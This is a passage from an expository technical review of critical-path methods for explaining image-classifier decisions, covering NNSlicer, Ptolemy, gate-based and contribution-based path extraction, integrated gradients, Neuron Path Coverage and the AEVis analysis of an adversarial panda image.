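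Comparing an input with the average can change the explanation considerably. Suppose the normal inputs to the toy network average (1, 1), so that the sum inside b2 averages 2 − 3 = −1. For the unusual input (4/3, 0), the sum is 8/3, an increase of 11/3. Of that increase, 2 · 1/3 = 2/3 comes from a1, which is slightly higher than usual. The other 3 comes from a2, which is lower than usual and has a negative weight. The effective path attributes b2's activation entirely to a1, whereas the comparison with the average attributes most of the increase to a2 being zero. The comparison is more useful to someone who wants to know why this input was unusual.

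To detect adversarial images, Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict an image's class from its NNSlicer slice. They flag an image if the tree and the network disagree. Training the tree requires only normal images, so the method doesn't depend on known attacks. They tested it on 17 attacks against ResNet10, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and compared it with the same kind of classifier using effective paths. Both detectors caught every adversarial image. On average, 83% of the images flagged using slices were adversarial, compared with 67% using effective paths.

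These figures are less impressive than they look, because the test set paired each successful adversarial image with its original, so half of the images were normal. If a detector catches all the adversarial images and 83% of its alarms are correct, it also flags about 20% of the normal images. For effective paths, that share is about 49%. Zhang and colleagues describe NNSlicer's false alarms as few, but even the lenient threshold used for the detection rate at 95% allows only a quarter as many. For an attack that changes a single pixel, only 50% of the alarms from effective paths were correct, which is no better than flagging every image. Qiu and colleagues' own detector, which uses similarity scores, might have done better than the decision tree.

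Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the extracted parts still work as a network. For each of 210 subsets of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they removed the connections that mattered least to that subset, without retraining. With NNSlicer, accuracy was still around 80% after they removed 55% of the weights. Accuracy was low when they used effective paths to decide which connections to remove, probably because this removes negative connections, which normally keep neurons from becoming too active. Effective paths can help to detect adversarial images even though they are a poor guide to which connections the network needs.

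NNSlicer is slow, however. It takes about 39 seconds to process a single image on ResNet10 and 553 seconds on the larger ResNet18. Processing images in large batches reduces this to 3.4 and 45.2 seconds per image.

### Detection during inference

A self-driving car has to recognise an altered road sign before acting on it, so even a one-second delay is too long. Gan and colleagues designed Ptolemy to extract paths while the network makes its prediction. In ordinary software, backward extraction took 15.4 times as long as the prediction on AlexNet and 50.7 times as long on ResNet-50. Most of this time goes into sorting and adding up contributions, which can't start until the prediction is finished.

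Ptolemy has faster ways to choose the neurons. It can replace the sorting with a fixed threshold, so each contribution needs one comparison. It can also work forwards, selecting the neurons with the largest activations in each layer while the network computes the next. Gan and colleagues simulated these variants on a processor with added circuits for path extraction, which increased its area by 5.2%. On AlexNet, backward extraction with sorting made a prediction take 12.3 times as long as normal, while forward extraction with fixed thresholds added only 2.1% to the normal time. On ResNet18, which is deeper, the forward variant roughly doubled the time.

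The forward variant was only slightly less accurate. On AlexNet, its AUROC was 0.03 below that of the original effective paths and 0.06 above that of gate-based paths. This is surprising, because forward extraction doesn't use the prediction. It selects highly active neurons, even those whose outgoing weights are near zero or whose effects are cancelled in the next layer. Such a path shows which neurons responded to the image but not which of them produced the decision, and a detector apparently loses little without that information.

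A more complete path can make detection worse. With backward extraction on AlexNet, the AUROC rose from 0.86 to 0.94 as Gan and colleagues increased θ from 0.1 to 0.5, but fell to 0.91 at θ = 0.9. They attribute the drop to the larger class paths overlapping more, which makes them harder to tell apart.

### Attackers who know the detector

The attacks described so far were designed to fool only the classifier. Gan and colleagues also tested Ptolemy against attackers who fully know the network and the detection method. The strongest of these attacks were harder to detect than ordinary ones, but Ptolemy still detected many of them. All of the attacks changed the network's prediction while altering the images only slightly.

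Ptolemy detected attacks about as well when the attacker chose a target class whose path was similar to the original class's path. This is encouraging because Wang and colleagues had trouble seeing any difference between the paths of a tabby cat and a tiger cat. However, the class pairs in this test had similarities of at most 0.34, while the most similar ImageNet classes reach 0.44, so the test may have left out the closest pairs.

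Gan and colleagues call their attacks a best effort and leave a more direct attack on the path to future work. A detector's success against its designers' own attacks is limited evidence that it will survive better ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason for caution by proving that anyone with a detector robust to changes up to a certain size could build a classifier robust to changes half as large.

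The construction is simple but far too slow to use. It takes a possibly altered image, searches all images within the smaller distance of it for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's class. The unaltered original is within that distance, so the search will find something. Any image it finds is within the larger distance of the original, where a robust detector rejects misclassified images, so the returned class is correct.

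Robust classifiers have proved very hard to build, so a claim to have a robust detector needs evidence as strong as a claim to have a robust classifier would. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. The AUROCs in the table above measure only how well path similarity detects a fixed set of attacks, and an attacker who can try others may evade detection more often.

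## Paths that reproduce a prediction without having produced it

The main evidence for gate-based paths as explanations was that they preserve the network's prediction. In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed that this evidence is weak, because a small part of a network can reproduce an output using neurons that were inactive when the full network computed it.

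### How pruning activates dead neurons

The pruning objective is to find the smallest set of neurons that preserves the output. Khakzar and colleagues write it with a limit on the size of the set:

minimise L(Φ(x), Φ(x; m ⊙ a)) subject to ‖m‖₀ ≤ κ

Φ(x) is the network's output for the input x, and a is the list of all its activations. The mask m has a 1 for each neuron to keep and a 0 for each neuron to switch off, and ⊙ multiplies m and a entry by entry. L measures the difference between the outputs with and without the mask, and κ is the largest number of neurons the mask may keep. Wang and colleagues' gates relax this mask by using continuous values instead of zeros and ones.

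The formula compares only outputs, so it does not rule out the side effect described earlier, in which switching off one neuron activates another that was dead.

This happens in the toy network with the normal input (2, 2). In the full network, b1 supplies the whole output of 4 and b2 is dead. Suppose we may keep only two of the four neurons:

| Neurons kept | b1 | b2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | 2 | off | 2 |
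| a2, b1 | 2 | off | 2 |
| a1, b2 | off | 4 | 4 |
| a2, b2 | off | 0 | 0 |

The other two pairs don't connect the input to the output, so they give 0. Only {a1, b2} preserves the output. In the full network, b2 received 4 from a1 and −6 from a2, which kept it at zero. Without a2, its activation is 4. The neurons that produced the output were a1, a2 and b1, but the pruning objective selects the wrong set, {a1, b2}, because it has two members instead of three.

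### Why a detector might still work

The toy network also illustrates why an anomaly detector might not be affected. This is only an illustration, not a finding of the paper.

Every normal input has the form (t, t), with t > 0, and gives y = 2t. Keeping {a1, b1} gives t, while keeping {a1, b2} gives 2t, so the smallest set that preserves the output is always {a1, b2}. For the unusual input (4/3, 0), b1 and b2 both contribute to the output, so the smallest set that preserves y = 4 is {a1, b1, b2}.

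With Qiu and colleagues' similarity score, a normal input scores 1 because all its connections are in the class path. The unusual input scores 0.5 because the class path contains only two of its four connections, a1→b2 and b2→y. Any threshold between 0.5 and 1 detects the anomaly.

However, the sets are misleading as explanations. Both kinds of input activate b1, and only the unusual one activates b2, but the sets suggest that b2 produces normal outputs and that the unusual input differs by also using b1.

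The detector works here because the extraction makes the same mistake for every normal input. This consistency may not hold in a large network, where many different sets of connections can preserve an output about equally well, as researchers have found for circuits in language models. If the search chose different sets for similar images, the class path would accumulate connections that carry little information about the class, and anomalies would be harder to detect.

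### How many selected neurons were dead

To show what the pruning objective allows, Khakzar and colleagues built a pruning algorithm that was meant to fail. It scores each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the output, which estimates how much the output would change without that neuron. It then repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring neuron that isn't dead and recalculates the scores. Dead neurons, which an ordinary pruner would remove first because they score zero, stay in the network and may become active after later removals.

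For the toy input (2, 2), b1 scores 4, a1 and a2 score 2 each, and b2 scores 0. If we break the tie by removing a2, b2 becomes active and the output rises to 6. The scores are now 2 for b1, 4 for b2 and 6 for a1, so the algorithm removes b1. The output returns to 4, and the remaining set is {a1, b2}.

The main experiment used VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images, with paths containing 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons the greedy algorithm selected were dead in the full network. The algorithm is designed to keep dead neurons, so this figure shows how bad a solution can be but doesn't estimate the typical case. The algorithm also never checks the output as it removes neurons, so measuring how closely its paths preserved the predictions would have strengthened the demonstration.

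The result for the gates of Wang and colleagues is more relevant in practice. With all gates starting at 1, as in the original method, the share of dead neurons was the 8% mentioned earlier. When the gates started at random values between 0 and 1, the paths moved further from the neurons active in the full network. This is probably because random gates weaken or nearly switch off many neurons before the first step, so the search starts from a network that already behaves differently.

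To see what the paths responded to, Khakzar and colleagues also generated images that maximised the output while only a given path was in use. For a photograph of figs, paths selected by contribution (a method explained below) produced images containing figs, even when the paths contained only 2% of the neurons. Most of the pruned paths produced images resembling noise, but those selected by gates that started at 1 did not. For a photograph of a bird, the top neuron that these gates selected in the last convolutional layer responded to feathers, and the top neuron selected by contribution responded to a bird's eye. These are only a few examples, judged by eye, but they agree with the counts of dead neurons.

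### What this means for gate-based paths

These results partly support Wang and colleagues' work. Their paths overlap considerably with those selected by contribution, and Khakzar and colleagues think this is why the original experiments found meaningful paths. Wang and colleagues' ablation test also remains valid. Switching off a dead channel in the full network changes nothing, so the few channels whose removal sharply lowered accuracy must have included active ones.

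However, the objective itself does little to keep the path close to the original computation. That closeness depends on the starting value Wang and colleagues used, whose role they did not discuss, and perhaps also on stopping after 30 steps. Running the optimisation for longer could produce a smaller path that preserves the prediction equally well but is less informative about how the network reached it.

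The 8% figure may not apply exactly to the original method. Wang and colleagues used one gate per channel, whereas the formula in the later paper has one per neuron. A channel is dead only if all its positions are zero, so channel-based paths probably include fewer dead units. But counting dead neurons misses other distortions. In the toy network, {a1, b1} contains no dead neuron, but b1 has an activation of 2 instead of 4. An active neuron can take on a different role after pruning without being counted.

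### Selecting neurons by their contribution

As an alternative, Khakzar and colleagues measure how much each neuron contributed to the output in the full network and keep the neurons with the highest scores. The simpler of the two measures they test is the marginal contribution, the change in the output when one neuron is set to zero. Measuring it exactly would take a separate run for each neuron, so they estimate it with the same product of activation and gradient that the greedy algorithm uses. A dead neuron always scores zero because its activation is zero.

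The estimate can differ from the result of an actual ablation. For the input (2, 2), the gradient for a2 is 1, so the estimate is that removing a2 would lower the output from 4 to 2. Actually removing it raises the output to 6, because b2 becomes active. The gradient still correctly describes the original computation, in which a2 contributed 2 through b1. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, similarly argue that interventions in general don't explain a neuron's effect in the unaltered network, because they compare that network with a modified version of it.

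The other measure is an approximation of the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides the result of a joint effort among the participants. For a layer with n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum covers every set S of the layer's other neurons. In the version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls baseline Shapley, v(S) is the output when the members of S have their actual values and the rest have a baseline value, here zero. The formula gives the average change in the output when neuron i is added, over every possible order of adding the neurons one at a time. A dead neuron gets a Shapley value of zero because its actual value equals its baseline value.

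There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets for each neuron, or about 9 × 10¹⁸ in a layer of just 64. Khakzar and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed for input features such as pixels. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value and averages the gradient along the way. For the neurons of a hidden layer, with a baseline of zero, the contribution of neuron j is

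cⱼ = aⱼ · ∫₀¹ ∂Φ(αa)/∂aⱼ dα

Here a is the list of activations in the layer, and α scales all of them from zero to their actual values. Khakzar and colleagues approximate the integral with 50 steps.

Averaging matters because the gradient at the actual value can be zero even for an important feature. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, which would suggest x doesn't matter. Integrated gradients assigns x the full change of 1. In general, the contributions add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

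Completeness also lets Khakzar and colleagues rank neurons from different layers in a single list, because the contributions in each layer add up to about the same total. But a layer with millions of neurons spreads this total over far more of them than a layer with a few thousand, so a single cut-off for the whole network may keep a smaller share of the neurons in the wide early layers.

Integrated gradients had been applied to hidden neurons before. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced conductance, which measures how much of the change in the output passes through a given neuron as the input moves from its baseline. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this is the same as integrating gradients along the values the hidden layer takes during the move. Khakzar and colleagues instead scale the hidden layer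 directly, so they need a baseline only for the neurons. They consider zero a better baseline for neurons than for pixels, because an inactive neuron means that its feature is absent, whereas a black pixel may be part of the object.

### How integrated gradients differs from the Shapley value

Khakzar and colleagues describe integrated gradients as an approximation of the Shapley value. More precisely, it corresponds to the Aumann–Shapley value, a related quantity for continuous changes that can differ from the Shapley value. Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with the Shapley value on the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x₁, which is the smaller value and so determines the result. The Shapley value assigns 1/2 to each variable. They call the choice between these answers somewhat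 subjective.

In the toy network, the difference bears directly on the problem of dead neurons. For the input (2, 2), the Shapley calculation adds a1 and a2 in both orders:

- If a1 comes first, the output rises from 0 to 6 and then falls to 4 when a2 joins.
- If a2 comes first, the output rises from 0 to 2 and then to 4 when a1 joins.

The average change is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for a1 and (−2 + 2)/2 = 0 for a2. Integrated gradients instead raises both values together from (0, 0) to (2, 2). Neuron b2 stays inactive along this path, so a1 and a2 contribute 2 each.

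The Shapley value for a2 is zero because one of the orders passes through (2, 0), where b2 becomes active. The same side effect made the pruning objective's result misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that mixtures of input and baseline, such as (2, 0), could be unlike anything in the training data and could distort the results. So in this example, the approximation describes the computation better than the exact value does.

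This doesn't make integrated gradients the only correct measure. Several proofs show that it is the only method satisfying a given set of axioms, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each proof fixes the class of methods and the route from baseline to input in advance. The axioms also don't guarantee useful results. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found that integrated gradients on pixels did poorly at highlighting the most important pixels, even though it satisfies completeness.

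A single score per neuron can also hide much of what the neuron does. Liu and colleagues trained a small handwritten-digit classifier and examined a neuron in its first hidden layer. On images of the digit 3, the neuron was active but contributed almost nothing to the output for "3". They divided its effect among the 16,384 routes to the output, each passing through one neuron in each of the two later hidden layers. Some routes made large positive contributions and others large negative ones, and these nearly cancelled. Selecting neurons by net contribution could leave such a neuron out of the path, although it was strongly involved in the computation.

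### From a path to an explanation in pixels

A list of thousands of neurons doesn't show which parts of an image the network responded to. Khakzar and colleagues therefore use the path to calculate how strongly each pixel affects the output. They call this method the pathway gradient.

Each neuron outside the path is frozen at the value it had for the original image, so that it becomes a constant. Setting these neurons to zero instead could activate dead neurons again. Freezing keeps all activations and the output the same whatever the path contains, even if it contains nothing, so in this case an unchanged output is no evidence that the path is right.

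The frozen network is locally linear, meaning its output is a linear function of the pixels for all images close enough to the original. A ReLU network's linear formula changes only when the sum inside some neuron crosses zero. Every neuron in the path has a positive sum, because dead neurons contribute nothing and so are not selected. A small enough change to the image therefore keeps these sums positive, and the frozen neurons cannot change at all.

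The distance to the nearest change of formula is the smallest |z|/‖∇z‖ among the neurons, where z is the sum inside a neuron and ∇z is its gradient with respect to the input. At (2, 2), the sum inside b2 is −2 and its gradient is (2, −3), so the full toy network's formula changes at a distance of 2/√13, or about 0.55. The path {a1, a2, b1} with b2 frozen keeps the same formula up to a distance of 2, where one of the inputs reaches zero. The proof guarantees that a region with an unchanged formula exists around any image, but not that it is large.

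The gradient is constant within this region and serves as the explanation. An ordinary gradient already ignores dead neurons, since small changes to the image don't affect them. The pathway gradient also ignores active neurons with low contributions, so it shows only the pixels that affect the output through the selected neurons.

This makes it better at explaining what is present in an image than what is missing. For the unusual toy input (4/3, 0), the ordinary gradient is 3 for the first value and −2 for the second. Neuron a2 is zero, so it is not in the path and its value is frozen. The pathway gradient is therefore 3 for the first value and 0 for the second, which does not show that the low second value matters. By contrast, NNSlicer's comparison with average activations attributed most of b2's increase to that value.

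Khakzar and colleagues argue that scoring neurons works better than scoring pixels because pixels depend on each other. Removing one pixel from a picture of a dog hardly affects whether anyone can recognise the dog, so each pixel appears unimportant. A neuron that responds to the dog's ear represents a group of related pixels, so its score reflects the importance of the whole group.

### Testing whether the explanation depends on the network

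An edge detector can highlight a bird's outline without using the network at all, so an image that highlights the outline may not explain the prediction "bird", even if it looks like a good explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed testing for this problem by replacing the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and comparing the explanations before and after. If an explanation hardly changes, it can't be describing what the network learned.

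Guided backpropagation, a popular method that discards negative gradients at each ReLU, failed this test because its explanations stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. Ordinary gradients passed. Integrated gradients on pixels gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores changed almost at once, but the outline of the bird remained visible after several groups of layers were randomised.

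Khakzar and colleagues ran the test on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images, and the pathway gradient passed clearly. This shows that the method doesn't work like an edge detector. It doesn't show that the method selects the right neurons, because a gradient through an arbitrary set of active neurons would also change with the weights.

Failing the test may be less conclusive than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images used. In its version of the test, each image contains more than one object but only one determines the label, so a good explanation has to highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version.

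### Testing whether the highlighted pixels matter

In another test, Khakzar and colleagues remove pixels from the image, starting with those each method ranks as least important, and measure how the output changes. If the output stays almost the same, the remaining pixels are sufficient for the prediction. They run this test on the full network, so a good result isn't specific to the frozen network.

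An image with missing pixels looks unlike anything the network has seen, and the output may change for that reason alone. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

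Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) takes the pixels that an attribution method ranks as most important, replaces them with a constant in all training and test images, and retrains the network from scratch. If accuracy drops sharply, the removed pixels contained information about the class that the remaining pixels did not. If it doesn't drop, the removed pixels may have been unimportant, or other pixels may contain the same information. In the ROAR experiments, most of the common attribution methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

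Khakzar and colleagues report both tests as the area under a curve. The curve shows the change in the output as more pixels are removed for the pixel-removal test, and the accuracy of the retrained networks for ROAR. Lower values are better for both. Grad-CAM, included for comparison, produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Birdsnap is a collection of bird photographs.

| Method | Pixel removal, ImageNet | ROAR, CIFAR-10 | ROAR, Birdsnap |
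|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.046 | 0.728 | 0.269 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.044 | 0.702 | 0.243 |
| Integrated gradients on pixels | 0.041 | 0.741 | 0.242 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.009 | 0.584 | 0.096 |
| Pathway gradient, marginal contribution | 0.010 | 0.580 | 0.117 |
| Pathway gradient, integrated gradients | 0.010 | 0.574 | 0.099 |
| The same, smoothed | 0.009 | 0.524 | 0.090 |

*Area under the curve; lower is better*

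The pathway gradient is far better than the methods that score pixels directly, and about as good as Grad-CAM, whose maps are much coarser. The two ways of scoring neurons give similar results, so the marginal contribution, which takes less compute, may be enough in practice.

The smoothed version has the best ROAR results, but smoothing uses no information about the network, so it can't make an explanation more faithful. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, confirmed that ROAR rewards blurry maps. Blurring lowered the accuracy after retraining, and so improved the score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. They also removed half of each photograph in a collection of bird images without using any explanation. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28% when they removed a single random rectangle, because a rectangle hides whole parts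 of a bird, while scattered missing pixels can be filled in from their neighbours.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) observed the same effect with a different method, whose ROAR results rose to match Grad-CAM's after smoothing. If the pixels that the pathway gradient highlights form larger patches, some of its advantage over pixel-based methods might therefore come from the shape of its maps. ROAR also provides only indirect evidence about a particular network, because it measures what a newly trained network can learn from the remaining pixels, and the new network may rely on different features.

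Khakzar and colleagues conclude from these tests that selection by contribution finds the neurons that correspond to critical input features. But the results support the explanations more strongly than the selection of the path. Khakzar and colleagues didn't compare against pathway gradients for gate-based paths, which they considered senseless to compute, or against those for random sets of active neurons. If a random set of the same size gave similar maps, the improvement would come from taking gradients through fewer neurons, regardless of which ones.

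## Paths that explain decisions and misclassifications

Khakzar and colleagues selected neurons by contribution to explain one image at a time. The same kind of selection can also show how a network usually arrives at a class, and where it processed a misclassified image differently. In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) used it to measure how thoroughly a network has been tested. Testers of ordinary software can check which statements and branches their tests have executed. Neuron coverage, an early equivalent for networks, counted how many neurons a test set activates, but a few inputs can be enough to activate all of them. Neuron Path Coverage (NPC) instead measures how varied the paths of the test inputs are.

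### Dividing the output among the neurons

NPC measures contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts with the output for the predicted class and divides it among the neurons of the layer below. It then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below that one, and so on down to the image. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives from the layer above. The relevances in each layer add up to the output that LRP started with.

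Versions of LRP differ in how they divide a neuron's relevance. The simplest rule follows the activation times weight of each incoming connection:

R(i←j) = [aᵢ · wᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖ · wₖⱼ] · Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of the upper neuron j, and R(i←j) is the share that goes to the lower neuron i. The neuron in the effective-path example received contributions of 5, 3, 1 and −1, so its value was 8. If its relevance is 4, each unit of contribution carries half a unit of relevance, and the shares are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which again add up to 4. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

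In a ReLU network without biases, this rule gives the same scores as Khakzar and colleagues' estimate, activation times gradient, so dead neurons again score zero.

Xie and colleagues extract a path by sorting each layer's neurons by relevance and keeping those with the largest positive values until the sum of these values exceeds a fraction α of the output. With α = 0.8, every layer of the path accounts for more than 80% of the output, so losses can't accumulate across layers as they do in effective paths.

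In the toy network, both inputs give an output of 4, so with α = 0.8 the neurons selected in each layer must have a total relevance above 3.2. For the normal input (2, 2), b1 has a relevance of 4 and a1 and a2 have 2 each, so the path is {a1, a2, b1}. It includes a2, which the effective path left out. For the unusual input (4/3, 0), b1 (4/3) and b2 (8/3) are both needed to pass the threshold, while a1 has the full 4, so the path is {a1, b1, b2}. Compared with the normal input's path, this one adds b2 and omits a2, which no longer contributes.

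### Masking critical and non-critical neurons

To test the paths, Xie and colleagues set the critical neurons of each training image to zero and counted how often the prediction changed. They then did the same with all the other neurons. The table gives the results for the α they chose for each network. SADL-1 and SADL-2 are convolutional networks with five and twelve layers. All the datasets have ten classes, and for ImageNet this is a subset.

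| Network and data | α | Share of each layer in the path | Predictions changed, critical neurons masked | Predictions changed, other neurons masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADL-1, handwritten digits | 0.8 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% |
| SADL-2, CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 0.7 | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 0.7 | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% |

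Masking a fifth of every layer might ruin any network, and Xie and colleagues don't compare the path with a random set of the same size. We can partially check this using the number of classes. With ten classes, a ruined network that assigned every image to the same class would change only about 90% of predictions. The rates close to 100% suggest that masking the path removes evidence for the predicted class in particular.

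Masking the other neurons tests whether the path is sufficient. Xie and colleagues report that this changes 0% to 3% of predictions, but their table has values up to 13.9%, with the highest all for ImageNet. The test is also lenient because it masks every neuron with negative relevance, and removing evidence against a class should make the network more likely to keep predicting it.

Some parts of the path are more necessary than others. When Xie and colleagues masked only the most relevant fifth of the path, 97.9% of predictions changed in VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, but only 9.1% in SADL-2. They infer that all of SADL-2's critical neurons matter. Redundancy would explain the SADL-2 result at least as well, since the rest of the path could apparently compensate for the masked fifth.

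### From single paths to the decision logic of a class

To give an overview of each predicted class, Xie and colleagues combine the paths of its training images. They write each path as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per neuron, and use K-means to group the lists into a chosen number of clusters. They then merge the paths in each cluster, keeping only neurons that occur in more than a fraction β of the cluster's paths. With β = 0.8, a neuron in a cluster of 100 paths must occur in at least 81 of them to be kept. Qiu and colleagues did not filter their class paths this way. The merged paths of all clusters and classes form what Xie and colleagues call the decision graph.

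A merged path can be much smaller than the individual paths. In SADL-2, with seven clusters per class and β = 0.9, the merged path contains 5.4% of each layer. Masking these neurons for every image in the cluster still changed 98.2% of predictions, while masking all the other neurons changed 1.6%.

To measure coverage, Xie and colleagues compare a test image's path with each merged path of its predicted class. They compute the Jaccard coefficient between the two paths in every layer and assign it to one of 200 equal intervals between 0 and 1. Coverage is the share of intervals, over all classes, clusters and layers, that contain at least one test image. With ten classes, four clusters per class and five layers, there are 10 × 4 × 5 × 200 = 40,000 intervals. An image can fill at most 20 of them, one per cluster and layer of its predicted class. In the toy network, normal inputs all have a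 coefficient of 1 in both layers, while the unusual input has 1/2 in both, so adding it to a test set of normal inputs raises coverage. A variant uses the activations along the merged path and their distance from those of the most similar training image.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure by replacing between 1% and 10% of a set of 1,000 test images with misclassified or adversarial ones. Coverage mostly rose as more images were replaced, and it rose more steadily than six older measures. It also correlated with how evenly the predictions were spread over the classes, with an average coefficient of 0.61 for sets of 100 images and 0.87 for sets of 500. That correlation follows partly from how the measure is defined, because with ten classes, images that all receive the same label can cover at most a tenth of the intervals.

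Higher coverage means that some images took unfamiliar paths, which is why researchers could later reuse relevance-based paths for detection. It doesn't explain why an image was misclassified. Xie and colleagues distinguish two possibilities: the path may resemble none of the known paths of the predicted class, or a dog's path may resemble a cat's. To explain a particular error, someone has to examine which neurons differ and what they respond to.

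### Datapaths of adversarial images

Explaining an adversarial example is easier in one respect: the analyst already knows that the image is abnormal and can compare it with the unaltered original. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, built a visual tool for this comparison, called AEVis. It extracts a datapath, which they define as the smallest set of neurons N that preserves the prediction:

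minimise (p(x) − p(x; N))² + λ|N|²

The squared difference compares the full network's prediction, p(x), with the prediction from the neurons in N alone. The other term penalises the number of neurons, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Analysts often selected the most active neurons, but Liu and colleagues avoided this because such neurons can respond to things unrelated to the label. In a photograph of a sheepdog with a ball, for example, the most active channel responded to the ball. Their own method selected channels that responded to the dog's ears and head, and one that responded to white strips with dark borders. They didn't understand this last choice until they looked at more photographs and noticed the white strip between a sheepdog's eyes. A path of highly active neurons can be enough for a detector, as with Ptolemy's forward variant, but a path that included the ball channel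 would be a poor explanation of the label "sheepdog".

Trying every subset of neurons is impossible in a large network, so Liu and colleagues simplify the problem in several steps. They treat each layer separately while leaving the others whole, choose entire channels instead of neurons, and replace the choice between keeping and removing channel j with a number zⱼ from 0 to 1. Finally, they approximate the change in the prediction by a linear formula:

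p(x) − p(x; z) ≈ Σ (1 − zⱼ) · qⱼ

Here qⱼ is the activation of channel j times the gradient of the prediction, summed over all positions in the channel. A single backward pass gives every qⱼ. The remaining step is to minimise (Σ (1 − zⱼ) · qⱼ)² + λ Σ zⱼ², a quadratic problem that standard software solves quickly.

Suppose a layer has four channels with q-values of 3, 1, −1 and 0, which add up to 3. With a very small λ, the best z-values are about 0.9, 0.3, 0 and 0, because 0.9 · 3 + 0.3 · 1 = 3 preserves the total at the lowest penalty. In general, the z-values strictly between 0 and 1 are proportional to the q-values. The approximation was meant to save time, but it also turns the search for an output-preserving subset into a ranking by contribution. Dead channels therefore can't enter the datapath, which avoids the weakness that Khakzar and colleagues found.

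### A panda that became a monkey

Liu and colleagues demonstrated AEVis on ResNet-101, which classified 96.3% of 1,000 unaltered images correctly but only 0.9% of their adversarial versions. The network classified the altered version of one image, a panda's head, as a guenon monkey. An expert compared the datapath for this and ten other altered panda images with the datapath for the eleven originals.

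In the lower layers, the activations along the two datapaths were almost identical. They began to differ clearly at one layer in the middle of the network and had almost nothing in common by the end. At that middle layer, the channel with the largest difference responded to black patches resembling a panda's ear. It was active for the originals but not for the altered images. In the next layer, a channel that responds to panda faces was also inactive for the altered images.

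This explains why the network no longer predicted a panda, but not why it predicted a monkey. The expert therefore examined how the altered image activated the datapath of real monkey photographs. The most active channel in that datapath responded to monkey faces, and its activity was concentrated in the top right corner of the picture. That corner contains a dark strip with a bright strip on each side, much like the face of a guenon.

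Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) returned to the same image in an extended version of the paper and found that the dark and bright strips could not fully explain the mistake, because they also appear in the original photograph, which the network had classified correctly. The improved tool could trace a selected group of neurons backwards by finding the smallest set of earlier channels that preserves their activation. Tracing the monkey-face neurons led to a channel that responds to animals' eyes. The attack had added a small eye-like spot to the top right corner, which together with the strips resembled the layout of a monkey's face. Tracing the missing ear led to a lower channel that normally detects black-and-white boundaries but did not respond to the outline of the ear in the altered image.

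The new analysis was possible partly because Cao and colleagues had changed how they select datapaths. They had noticed that an image may have more than one best datapath. In a small network trained on CIFAR-10, two datapaths preserved the prediction for a photograph of a deer almost equally well. Each contained a different channel that detected the deer's head. If the method chooses one of these channels for the original image and the other for the altered image, the two datapaths look different even though the network processed both images in the same way.

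Cao and colleagues therefore extract the datapaths one after another and penalise each one for differing from those already extracted. Because the penalty encourages datapaths to share channels, any remaining differences are better evidence of a real difference, while shared channels are weaker evidence of a real similarity. The new version also optimises the actual prediction instead of the linear approximation, much as Wang and colleagues trained their gates, so dead channels could presumably enter the datapaths again.

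### How good is the explanation?

The clearest numerical test in the 2020 paper measures how often misclassified images show the pattern seen in the panda image, in which the altered image's datapath moves away from the original's and merges with that of the wrong class. Cao and colleagues count the pattern as present if the balance shifts towards the wrong class in each of the last eight layers. They tested 100 ImageNet classes and compared each misclassified image with the five images of the wrong class whose datapaths were most similar to its own. They found an average of 0.209 such patterns per misclassified image, or about 4% of comparisons, versus 0.123, or about 2.5%, with the gates of Wang and colleagues. The criterion is strict, but these rates still suggest that most misclassifications follow the pattern less clearly than the panda's does.

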